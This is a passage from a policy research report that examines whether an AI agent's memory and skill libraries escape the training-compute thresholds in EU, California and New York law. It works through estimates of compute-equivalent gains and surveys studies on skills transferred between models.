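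Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results and ran no experiments of their own. They usually looked for a small model that beat a much larger one when given the technique, which gives a lower bound on the compute the technique is worth. For example, they looked at versions of RETRO made by adding retrieval to models that were already trained. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval predicted text better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger model took about 43 times as much compute to train.

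| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (RETRO) | Over 43 on Wikitext103, 8 to 17 on web text, almost none on two other sets | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
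| Coding agent that tests and revises its work (LATS) | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it studied improved performance on at least one benchmark by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The paper warned that rules built around large training runs would miss improvements that take so little compute.

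They had little confidence in the individual estimates, partly because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks where their methods do best. They also warned against comparing an agent with a bare model that can't open files or store anything, since no amount of training compute would let the bare model do the agent's tasks. A fairer comparison is between two agents.

### A worked example

If no suitable larger model exists, a researcher can assume that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, s, to the score. A technique that adds g points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

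C'/C = 10^(g/s)

*Memento-Skills* gives a g of 13.7 points on GAIA, where an agent that improved its skills outscored one that retrieved skills but never revised them. Nobody has measured s, the points gained per tenfold increase in training compute, for this agent. If s is 10 points, improving the skills raised the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^1.37, or about 23.

This figure is fragile. With only 65 test questions, two fewer correct answers would have cut it to about 12. The assumed slope matters even more. At 20 points per tenfold increase, the gain would be about 5, and at 5 points it would be about 550. Using the same kind of formula, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for a combination of techniques in mathematics, and they took such figures as a sign that the assumption was failing.

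In the extreme case, s is zero. Training a larger model on public text won't teach it that one insurer files the CMS1500 under finance. A note stating this rule raises the agent's score, but no amount of ordinary training compute would, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite or meaningless.

At the other extreme, the gain is 1 if memory adds nothing to the score, because 10^0 = 1. With the same slope of 10, the gain is about 1.3 if notes add one point, and below 1 if they lower the score. Held-out tasks in Continual-ARC are roughly a case of no gain. With the best notes that Lenton and colleagues tested, GLM-5.3 Flash spent 74% less than its reset control on seen tasks, but its saving on held-out tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. More training compute, by contrast, tends to help across many kinds of task. An agent with a gain of 23 on the tasks it has practised is therefore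 not equivalent to an agent whose model took 23 times the compute to train, and reports of any such figure need to state which tasks it covers.

### Later versions of the measure

Researchers have since let the gain from a better training method vary with scale instead of treating it as fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The better method needs only C/f(C) to match the result the old method reaches with compute C. The paper compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design and found a gain of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one.

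Their experiments also showed that gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply. Several improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain. The experiments covered small models and changes to training, so they don't directly measure memory. But they are a good reason not to estimate an agent's total gain by multiplying its gain from notes by its gain from longer thinking.

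The slope also changes with scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the scores that good models reach for a given amount of training compute. On each of six benchmarks, the scores followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply in the middle and flattening near a ceiling. A memory gain of 13.7 points therefore corresponds to far more compute near the ceiling than in the middle. For mathematics, the whole curve shifted upwards over time as developers improved their methods, so a slope measured in one year may be wrong the next.

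*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many benchmarks on a common capability scale, which reduces the dependence on any one benchmark. It then measures how much less training compute a given level of capability needs over time, and how much more capability a given amount of compute produces. For memory, though, an average across benchmarks could hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

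### Training on stored experience

All these calculations assume fixed weights. If a developer also trains on an agent's stored experience, total training compute rises by 6N FLOP per token. Whether that later training counts under a law depends on the law's definitions.

*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in November, describes a system that trains adapters one skill at a time. The system selects a skill if the agent already performs it well enough, or if memory contains at least two successful demonstrations by a stronger model. It then trains an adapter on the recorded actions.

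The system keeps the notes after training on them, because training on a note doesn't guarantee that the model has learned it. It then compares the trained model without notes to the original model with notes, on examples kept out of training. It removes the notes for a skill from searchable memory only if the trained model passes a minimum score and comes close enough to the original's score or beats it. Otherwise the agent keeps using them. In a simulated shop, for instance, one agent had to buy a navy-blue hoodie in a given size for under $60. It used stored notes to write the search query and its trained weights for the other four steps.

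Yang and colleagues compared notes, training and the combination, using Qwen3-8B as the model:

| Benchmark | Notes, frozen weights | Trained weights, no notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 82.1 | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 75.0 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| Crafter (survival game) | 26.9 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 64.2 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
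| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 50.6 | 51.5 | 53.7 |
| FinQA (financial calculations) | 64.0 | 66.9 | 69.3 |

Training alone scored higher than notes alone on every benchmark, and the combination did best. The test tasks were new but came from the benchmarks the agent had practised on, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar kinds of work.

Checking skills before removing records helped preserve the score on HotpotQA. Three of five skills passed, which let the system remove 331 of 600 records from the searchable memory, and the score fell only from 71.1 to 70.9. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 67.6, and removing almost all records right after training lowered it to 66.8.

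The training itself took little compute. For ALFWorld, it took 5,004 updates of four examples each, with at most 16,384 tokens per example, or no more than 3.3 × 10^8 tokens in total. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 6ND gives at most 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than 0.0002% of the EU threshold. This excludes the compute used to collect the demonstrations and run the checks.

Training can also make a model better at using its memory. *CoReMem* (2026) tested agents on chains of related programming tasks from software projects not used in training. Compared with no memory, memory and training together raised the number of tasks solved by 22% to 27% and reduced token use by 9% to 19%. With the same memory, training reduced the number of steps needed by 24% for a model with 9 billion parameters and by 8% for one with 27 billion.

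Some of what a harness contributes may be hard to move into a model's weights. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to reproduce the results of a model working inside a harness. Trained models of the same size did worse than the model in the harness, although larger trained models, longer reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's theoretical explanation is that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, a harness that carries out a search can solve problems that a model limited to a short chain of reasoning cannot. This limit applies to procedures that need many steps, so it does not apply to a filing rule.

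Lenton and colleagues expect harnesses to become thinner over time and to serve mainly to feed experience into the weights. For a single agent, this would add little to the training total. One pass over the claims agent's 10^9 tokens would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.006% of the EU threshold. But a developer that pooled the experience of a million such agents would have 10^15 tokens, and training on 1.7% of them would take 10^25 FLOP, which equals the threshold.

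## What existing compute triggers count

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that uses training compute to pick out the most powerful AI models. None of their thresholds mentions notes, skills or retrieval. So whether an agent's memory counts depends on how lawyers read general words such as "training", "model" and "modification".

Three versions of the claims agent help test the wording. In the first, the developer builds a library of claims-filing skills before release and ships it with the model. In the second, an insurer's agent starts with an empty library and fills it over a year of work. In the third, the developer collects the records of the agent's work, known as traces, and trains the model on them.

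### The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These providers, the companies that develop the models and place them on the market, must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence.

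The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 51. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, labels passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and there are no such labels in this article. The page still refers readers to 2025 guidelines for the details.

### What the Commission includes in the total

Those details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the guidelines don't bind providers. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

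The guidelines define training compute in two ways. The narrow definition includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, so compute an agent uses to write or read notes doesn't count. The Commission uses this definition for smaller models, including to decide whether a model is general-purpose, with 10^23 FLOP as a rough indicator. It uses a wider, cumulative definition to decide whether a model presents systemic risk.

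The wider definition comes from recital 111 of the Act. (Recitals are introductory passages that explain an EU law and help courts interpret it.) This one includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. From this the Commission derives a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then gives examples of what to include and what to leave out:

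| Included | Not included |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly updates the weights | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including data the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the provider builds into the model | Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate |
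| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them |

The sources differ on when to stop counting compute. The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" suggests that counting stops at release. Under the guidelines, however, any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, and providers below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute throughout it. So in the Commission's view, a provider that fine-tunes its model six months after release should add that compute to the total. A court could instead follow the recital's narrower wording.

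### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law blog Alston Privacy. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The law sets no cutoff date for counting later work.

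The same number appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition. The governor signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original definition required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's compute wording almost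 exactly and applies from 1 January 2027.

Neither state defines "material modifications". Courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change weights, so under this approach "other material modifications" would mean other changes to the weights. Adding a folder of skills wouldn't qualify.

Both laws could also be read more broadly. They define an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs, and an agent together with its memory fits that description. They also define "model weight" separately, as a number adjusted through training, but don't use that term in the compute definition. A lawyer could argue that the drafters would have written "modifications to the model weights" if that was all they meant. However, the threshold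 depends on the computing power used to train the model, and writing notes isn't training in the ordinary sense.

Applied to the claims agent, the texts give these answers:

| | EU AI Act and guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ships a skill library | Disputable, probably not counted | Disputable, probably not counted |
| Customer's agent builds a library | Not counted | Not counted |
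| Developer trains on the traces | Training counted, production of the traces disputable | Training counted, production of the traces disputable |

### A skill library shipped with the model

Suppose the developer runs its agent on 10,000 practice claims before release and packages the resulting skills with the model. There is a reasonable case for counting the compute used in those runs under the EU guidelines. The general rule covers everything that contributes to the model's capabilities and includes weight updates only as an example. The Commission already counts some run-time compute, such as the compute a model uses to generate synthetic data. The exception for lessons learned by people doesn't fit this case, because the agent writes the lessons and uses them itself.

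The case against counting is probably stronger. Article 51 is the binding text, and it refers to computation used for the model's training. All three examples in recital 111 normally lead to changes in the weights. The Act also distinguishes a model from the AI system built around it, and a skill library looks more like part of the system. A developer that trains a small separate model to pick the right skill, as *Memento-Skills* did, could argue that this is an auxiliary model and leave that compute out too.

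The answer would rarely affect whether a model crosses the threshold. If the original training took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the 2 × 10^20 FLOP used on the practice claims would raise the total to 9.9002 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission asks providers to report their compute to two significant figures and accepts estimates within 30% of the true amount, so the compute used to build the library would not show up in the reported figure. The developer would need to practise on about 5 million claims to reach 10^25 FLOP.

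For a model that is already above the threshold, other parts of these laws matter more than the compute count. In the EU, a provider must keep assessing systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, and the Code of Practice sets out ways to do this. A provider that builds its own model into a larger product still has these duties under the Act.

California's SB 53 and New York's law require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This wording doesn't depend on FLOP, so a library that made a model much better at finding security flaws could plausibly count, even if it took almost no compute to build. Neither law sets a test for "substantially", but both require large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Developers could therefore choose different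 tests, such as what the whole product can do or only whether the weights changed.

### A library built by a customer

The insurer's library is the easiest case because the agent builds it after the model's release, the insurer, not the provider, is responsible for it, and no weights change. In California and New York, later work counts only if "the developer" applies it to the model. Under all three laws, the compute total does not change during the year.

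The insurer might still have duties of its own if it had changed the model enough to become a provider. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls cases that meet this test exceptional.

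For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the one-third limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the insurer's agent files 10,000 claims in the year, it uses 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the limit is about 17,000 times higher. The insurer would be far below the limit even if a regulator treated all of the agent's ordinary work as training.

This indicator is in some tension with the rule behind it. The Commission justifies a relative limit on the grounds that a modification usually means training on more data, which takes more compute for a larger model. That reasoning doesn't apply to memory, because a very useful note can take almost no compute to write. An insurer could therefore change its agent's capabilities significantly while using far less compute than the indicator specifies. Its best defence would be that it had changed its own system, not the model. The Act supports this defence, because it has separate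 obligations for providers of AI systems.

Whether the compute counts is less clear if the provider also runs the memory. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, for example, reorganises customers' notes after the model's release. The guidelines treat later development by the provider as part of the model's lifecycle, but counting this compute seems too broad a reading, because reorganising one customer's notes doesn't develop the model that other customers use. The case for counting it would be stronger if a provider pooled lessons from many customers and gave them to everyone, which is close to releasing a skill library in an update.

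### Training on the traces

If the developer later trains its model on the agent's traces, the compute for that training counts in all three places, even if the memory did not count before. Both state laws name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU guidelines include any compute that directly updates the weights.

The compute that produced the traces is harder to classify. The guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the provider discards. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ones.

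Suppose a model with 10^11 parameters took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its developer then collects 10^15 tokens of traces from a million claims agents and trains on the best 1%. The extra training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. But the agents used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to produce the traces. If producing the traces counts as generating synthetic data, the total is about 20 times the EU threshold and twice the American one.

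The developer could reply that its customers ran those agents to get claims filed, and that the work would have happened anyway. Unlike the Commission's 100 samples, the discarded traces weren't produced to find good training data. This seems a fair distinction for ordinary customer use. That argument wouldn't help a developer that ran the agents itself on practice claims to collect training data.

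Under the guidelines' exception for public data, the developer could leave out the compute that generated its practice traces if it published them, even though the model would learn exactly the same things. The Commission made this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. An insurer's real claims would be too confidential to publish, but it might be possible to publish made-up ones.

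The state laws have no rule on synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt tasks before the developer can reward good attempts, so it's natural to count those attempts as computing "for" that training. If a developer instead fine-tunes on traces that customers produced months earlier, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the computing that produced those traces counts.

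A customer that does the training itself is in a better position. In the EU, it would become a provider only if it passed the one-third test or otherwise changed the model significantly. If it trains through the provider's online service, the provider may count as the modifier, because the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor. In California, a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. An insurer that uses a tiny fraction of that to fine-tune someone else's model probably doesn't qualify, although the original training run counts toward whether the model is a frontier model.

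### Routes that don't depend on FLOP

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission must base this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the annex, the first criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The remaining criteria are the model's reach, including its number of users, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. These evaluations can cover how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools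 it can use.

The last group of criteria could cover memory. A notebook that the model can search and edit is arguably a tool, and an evaluation of how well a model adapts could reasonably let it take notes. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a model with a low FLOP count could still be designated.

The Commission designates a model, not a particular customer's agent, so one insurer's excellent claims library would be a poor reason to impose duties on the model's provider. Evidence that the model rivals the most advanced ones across many kinds of work whenever its users give it a memory would be a better reason. The test results so far make that hard to show. In Continual-ARC, notes saved a lot of effort on familiar rules but no measurable amount on new ones, so a high score after practice is weak evidence of general adaptability.

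Designation is also slow compared with memory growth. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and objective reasons. Meanwhile, its customers can keep building libraries that the Commission may know nothing about.

Under Article 51, a model can also belong to the systemic-risk class because an evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. At present, though, only the compute thresholds oblige a provider to notify the Commission, so a provider below them has little reason to do so. The Commission can also change the thresholds or add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in the main law. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware only as examples of developments that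 might justify a change, so improvements from memory could justify one too.

California has no power of designation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but amendments removed this power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass any change.

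The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover its model, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. All three favour training compute over a measure of memory, which grows after release and may be stored on a customer's private servers. Still, the California Legislature recognised in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

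New York gives regulators somewhat more discretion. The New York State Senate's amendment creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. The office could perhaps ask large developers for information about their agents' memory. Its legal basis for extending the Act to models below 10^26 operations would be weaker, because the power to implement a law doesn't normally include the power to rewrite its definitions. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report that can recommend such changes.

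Both state laws also cover AI that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months unless they set or agree to another schedule. If a developer's own agents spent a year building skills for AI research or hacking, those assessments would be an obvious place to examine those skills. But like the transparency reports, the summaries are required only if the underlying model is above the compute threshold.

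### Proposals in the US Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Its requirements would vary with developer size and include independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Developer size doesn't change when an agent writes notes, so these tiers would also miss capability gained from memory. The continuing assessments might detect it if they covered the agent as people use it.

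## Whether the gap in compute thresholds matters

A compute threshold can't measure what an agent learns through notes and skills. How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for and how much memory can improve a model that falls below it, and researchers disagree about both.

### Gains from outside the model

The fullest case that the gap matters is *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their criticism extends beyond compute thresholds to much other regulation of advanced AI and to companies' own safety policies, which rely on an estimate of what a model can do, usually made before release. This approach works well if training largely settles a model's abilities, but less well as more progress comes from "non-model gains", their term for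 improvements that don't come from pre-training or the standard training that follows it.

They divide these gains by source. Inference gain comes from using more compute at run time. For example, recursive self-aggregation let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a "zero-day", a security flaw the software's makers didn't know about. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers never had, such as classified data on software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens.

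This scheme has no separate category for memory. Notes and skill libraries are part of the harness, so they mostly belong under systems gain. How retrieval is classified depends on the documents being searched. A search tool for Wikipedia is a systems gain, but the same tool searching a government's secret list of software flaws would produce an asset gain.

Memory also resembles continual learning, which Goemans and colleagues list as a future concern because it typically requires changing the weights. They worry that a model that keeps learning could drift into unsafe behaviour after passing its tests, either by accident or because someone fed it bad data. An agent with frozen weights and a growing memory could drift in much the same way today.

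Goemans and colleagues argue mainly that developers are likely to underestimate their models, a problem they call "elicitation failure". Before release, a developer tries various tools, prompts and harnesses to elicit a model's best performance, and measures the results. The best result is a reliable upper limit on the model's capability only if nobody finds a better set-up later. But building a harness costs little compared with training a model, many outside teams can try, and a successful design spreads freely. Goemans and colleagues accept that most products built on AI models don't extend what AI can do, but predicting which ones will is difficult.

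### A weaker link between compute and capability

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates how far extra run-time compute could carry a model past a threshold. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and Ord's rule of thumb is:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra run-time compute

Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold, and its user gives it 10,000 times the normal run-time compute. It should then perform roughly like a model trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, which is above the American thresholds as well as the European one. Ord adds that many current techniques reach a plateau where more compute stops helping, although developers were quickly finding ways to use more. OpenAI's o3, for example, made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's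 smallest reasoning model. Longer thinking helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

The user has to pay for this extra compute on every task. Ord expects the expense to make open-weight models, which anyone can download, less attractive and less dangerous. Memory weakens this argument because if an agent finds a good procedure after hours of expensive reasoning and writes it down, other agents can use it and pay only for the compute needed to read it.

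Counting run-time compute toward the legal threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A model has a single total for training compute, but its run-time compute depends on who is using it and for what. Ord points out that a threshold would then have to regulate dangerous uses instead of dangerous objects, which is harder. It would also miss capability gained from memory, as the earlier comparison of two claims agents showed.

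Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The model Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which had more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker also notes that retrieval adds "minimal or no FLOP" while supplying the up-to-date knowledge that some biological and cybersecurity risks depend on. In addition, a FLOP count describes a single model, but many products combine several models and tools.

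Most of the progress in small models that Hooker describes came from better data and training methods, so it isn't evidence about memory. It shows that the same FLOP total corresponds to different levels of capability in different years, and a new model below the threshold may match an older one far above it. But this doesn't mean that the most capable models in any given year are small.

### The threshold as a first filter

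Heim and Koessler respond directly to Hooker and accept that compute is a crude measure. They argue that a threshold only has to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, early and cheaply, and doesn't have to measure risk.

A crude measure should therefore trigger mainly modest duties, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model. The evaluation results can then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although a platform's size is a poor guide to how harmful it is.

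On this view, memory is a problem for the threshold only if it changes which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler, who discuss improvements after training in general, doubt that it would. They expect such techniques to improve models gradually, without letting them "leapfrog" models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Larger models can use the same techniques, and some techniques work better on them, so the ranking of models should change little. They recommend that regulators set the threshold according to what complete systems can do, rather than what bare models can do. Regulators could also lower the threshold by a factor of ten or so to allow for better techniques in future.

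Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from the time of GPT-4, similarly defends compute thresholds. It argues that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the leading language models.

Growth in training compute may have strengthened this defence. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the leading models were trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations and that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring the leading models to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 operations. To rival them, a model just below the EU threshold of 10^25 would need memory to make up for at least a 16-fold gap in training compute.

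Stronger models also appear to make better use of the notes and skills they are given. In *Continual-ARC*, notes from a stronger model clearly helped Qwen3.5-9B only when both models had expert guidance. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave models a library of robot skills written by people. Weaker models mostly recombined these skills, while stronger ones kept what was useful and wrote new code where the library was inadequate. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that stronger models also carried out stored procedures more reliably over long inputs. The most capable agents with memory therefore probably run on models already above the threshold.

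Goemans and colleagues discuss this objection under "alternative views". They acknowledge that many of the best-known systems gains, including Big Sleep's, relied on models at or near the frontier, so the model still limits what a harness can do. They reply that better harnesses give more people access to a given level of capability, even if the frontier stays ahead.

They also consider the objection that other forms of regulation are premature or unworkable, and might produce an expensive patchwork. They don't claim that all of these forms could start now, but argue that waiting for the present approach to fail would leave regulators unprepared. They want to add to model-level rules, not replace them. *Beyond Training* finds a similar position across the literature, that compute thresholds are useful for screening models but aren't enough on their own.

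Much of this disagreement is about whether rank or absolute capability matters more. If a regulator is looking for abilities that no AI has had before, rank is a good guide, because those abilities will probably appear first in the strongest agents. Rank is less useful for a known danger, such as an agent that can break into hospital networks. That agent is still dangerous when a better one exists, although the better one might help the hospitals defend themselves.

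### A small model with a borrowed library

The first-filter defence would fail if a developer could take a small model, give it a skill library written by a stronger system, and get an agent close to the frontier. *Beyond Training* cites four ways, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to get a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of run-time compute. Borrowing a skill library is closest to reusing components, but it needs no training.

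*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such libraries, one for simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, and one for tasks on working copies of websites. The system rewrote each record of a successful task as a short program and looked for recurring sequences of steps. GPT-4o then turned these sequences into skills in code and tested them. The researchers gave the finished libraries, unchanged, to other models. The table gives success rates on new tasks of each kind.

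| Model | Household, no library | Household, with library | Web, no library | Web, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B is very probably far below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a model with 9 billion parameters would have to train on about 185 trillion tokens to reach it. On household tasks, five borrowed skills raised its score above that of GPT-4o without a skill library and level with that of GPT-5-chat with one. On web tasks, it gained less than three points and fell slightly further behind GPT-5-chat. The household tasks share a few basic routines, so a handful of skills can cover most of them, while the websites are much more varied.

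*SkillCommit* (2026) also found large gains for Qwen3.5-9B. Across four tasks, skills written by GPT-5.4 raised its accuracy by an average of 21 points, and skills written by a mid-sized Qwen model raised it by 26. *WikiSkill* likewise found that stronger models don't necessarily write better skills. Skills from a model with 4 billion parameters helped one with 31 billion, although some contained workarounds that held back the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models below the threshold can therefore produce useful skill libraries.

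A weak model may be unable to follow a skill that works well for a strong one. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models public skills that had improved a strong model's results. In six of eight combinations of model and task, the weaker model did worse with the skill than without it. The strong model had been performing steps that the skill left out, such as inspecting the file first and checking the result afterwards.

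Lan and colleagues then adapted the skills. Their system lines up the records of both models on the same tasks, identifies the steps that the weak model leaves out or does badly, and adds instructions for them. It repeats this up to six times, using 20 practice tasks and another 30 to choose the best version. Some of the results were:

| Weak model and task | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill | Strong model, original skill |
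|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, questions on Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 74.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini caught up with the strong model on data analysis, but in most cases a wide gap remained. Lan and colleagues explain that adding instructions can fix missing steps but do little about a missing ability. The adapted spreadsheet skill also raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on a related set of questions about tables, from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2%.

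The strong model benefits from the adapted skills too. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 rose from 67.5% to 81.3% with the skill adapted for GPT-5.4-mini. Its lead over the smaller model grew from 11 points without any skill to about 30 when both used the adapted skill. This supports Heim and Koessler's view of rankings. However, GPT-4.1-mini's disadvantage shrank from about 44 points to 28 when both models used the skill adapted for it, so a shared library doesn't always favour the stronger model.

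*SEAR* (2026) tested inherited libraries in robotics and put their benefit at 8 to 10 points, based on 1,510 pairs of models and tasks. The libraries helped even on tasks that a model had never solved alone. In one case, a robot failed to pick up a banana in all ten tests, then succeeded in all ten using a skill from an earlier task. But even a strong model can do worse with the wrong material. On one set of tasks, a library lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 46.9% to 42.4%.

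### Sharing a bank of experience

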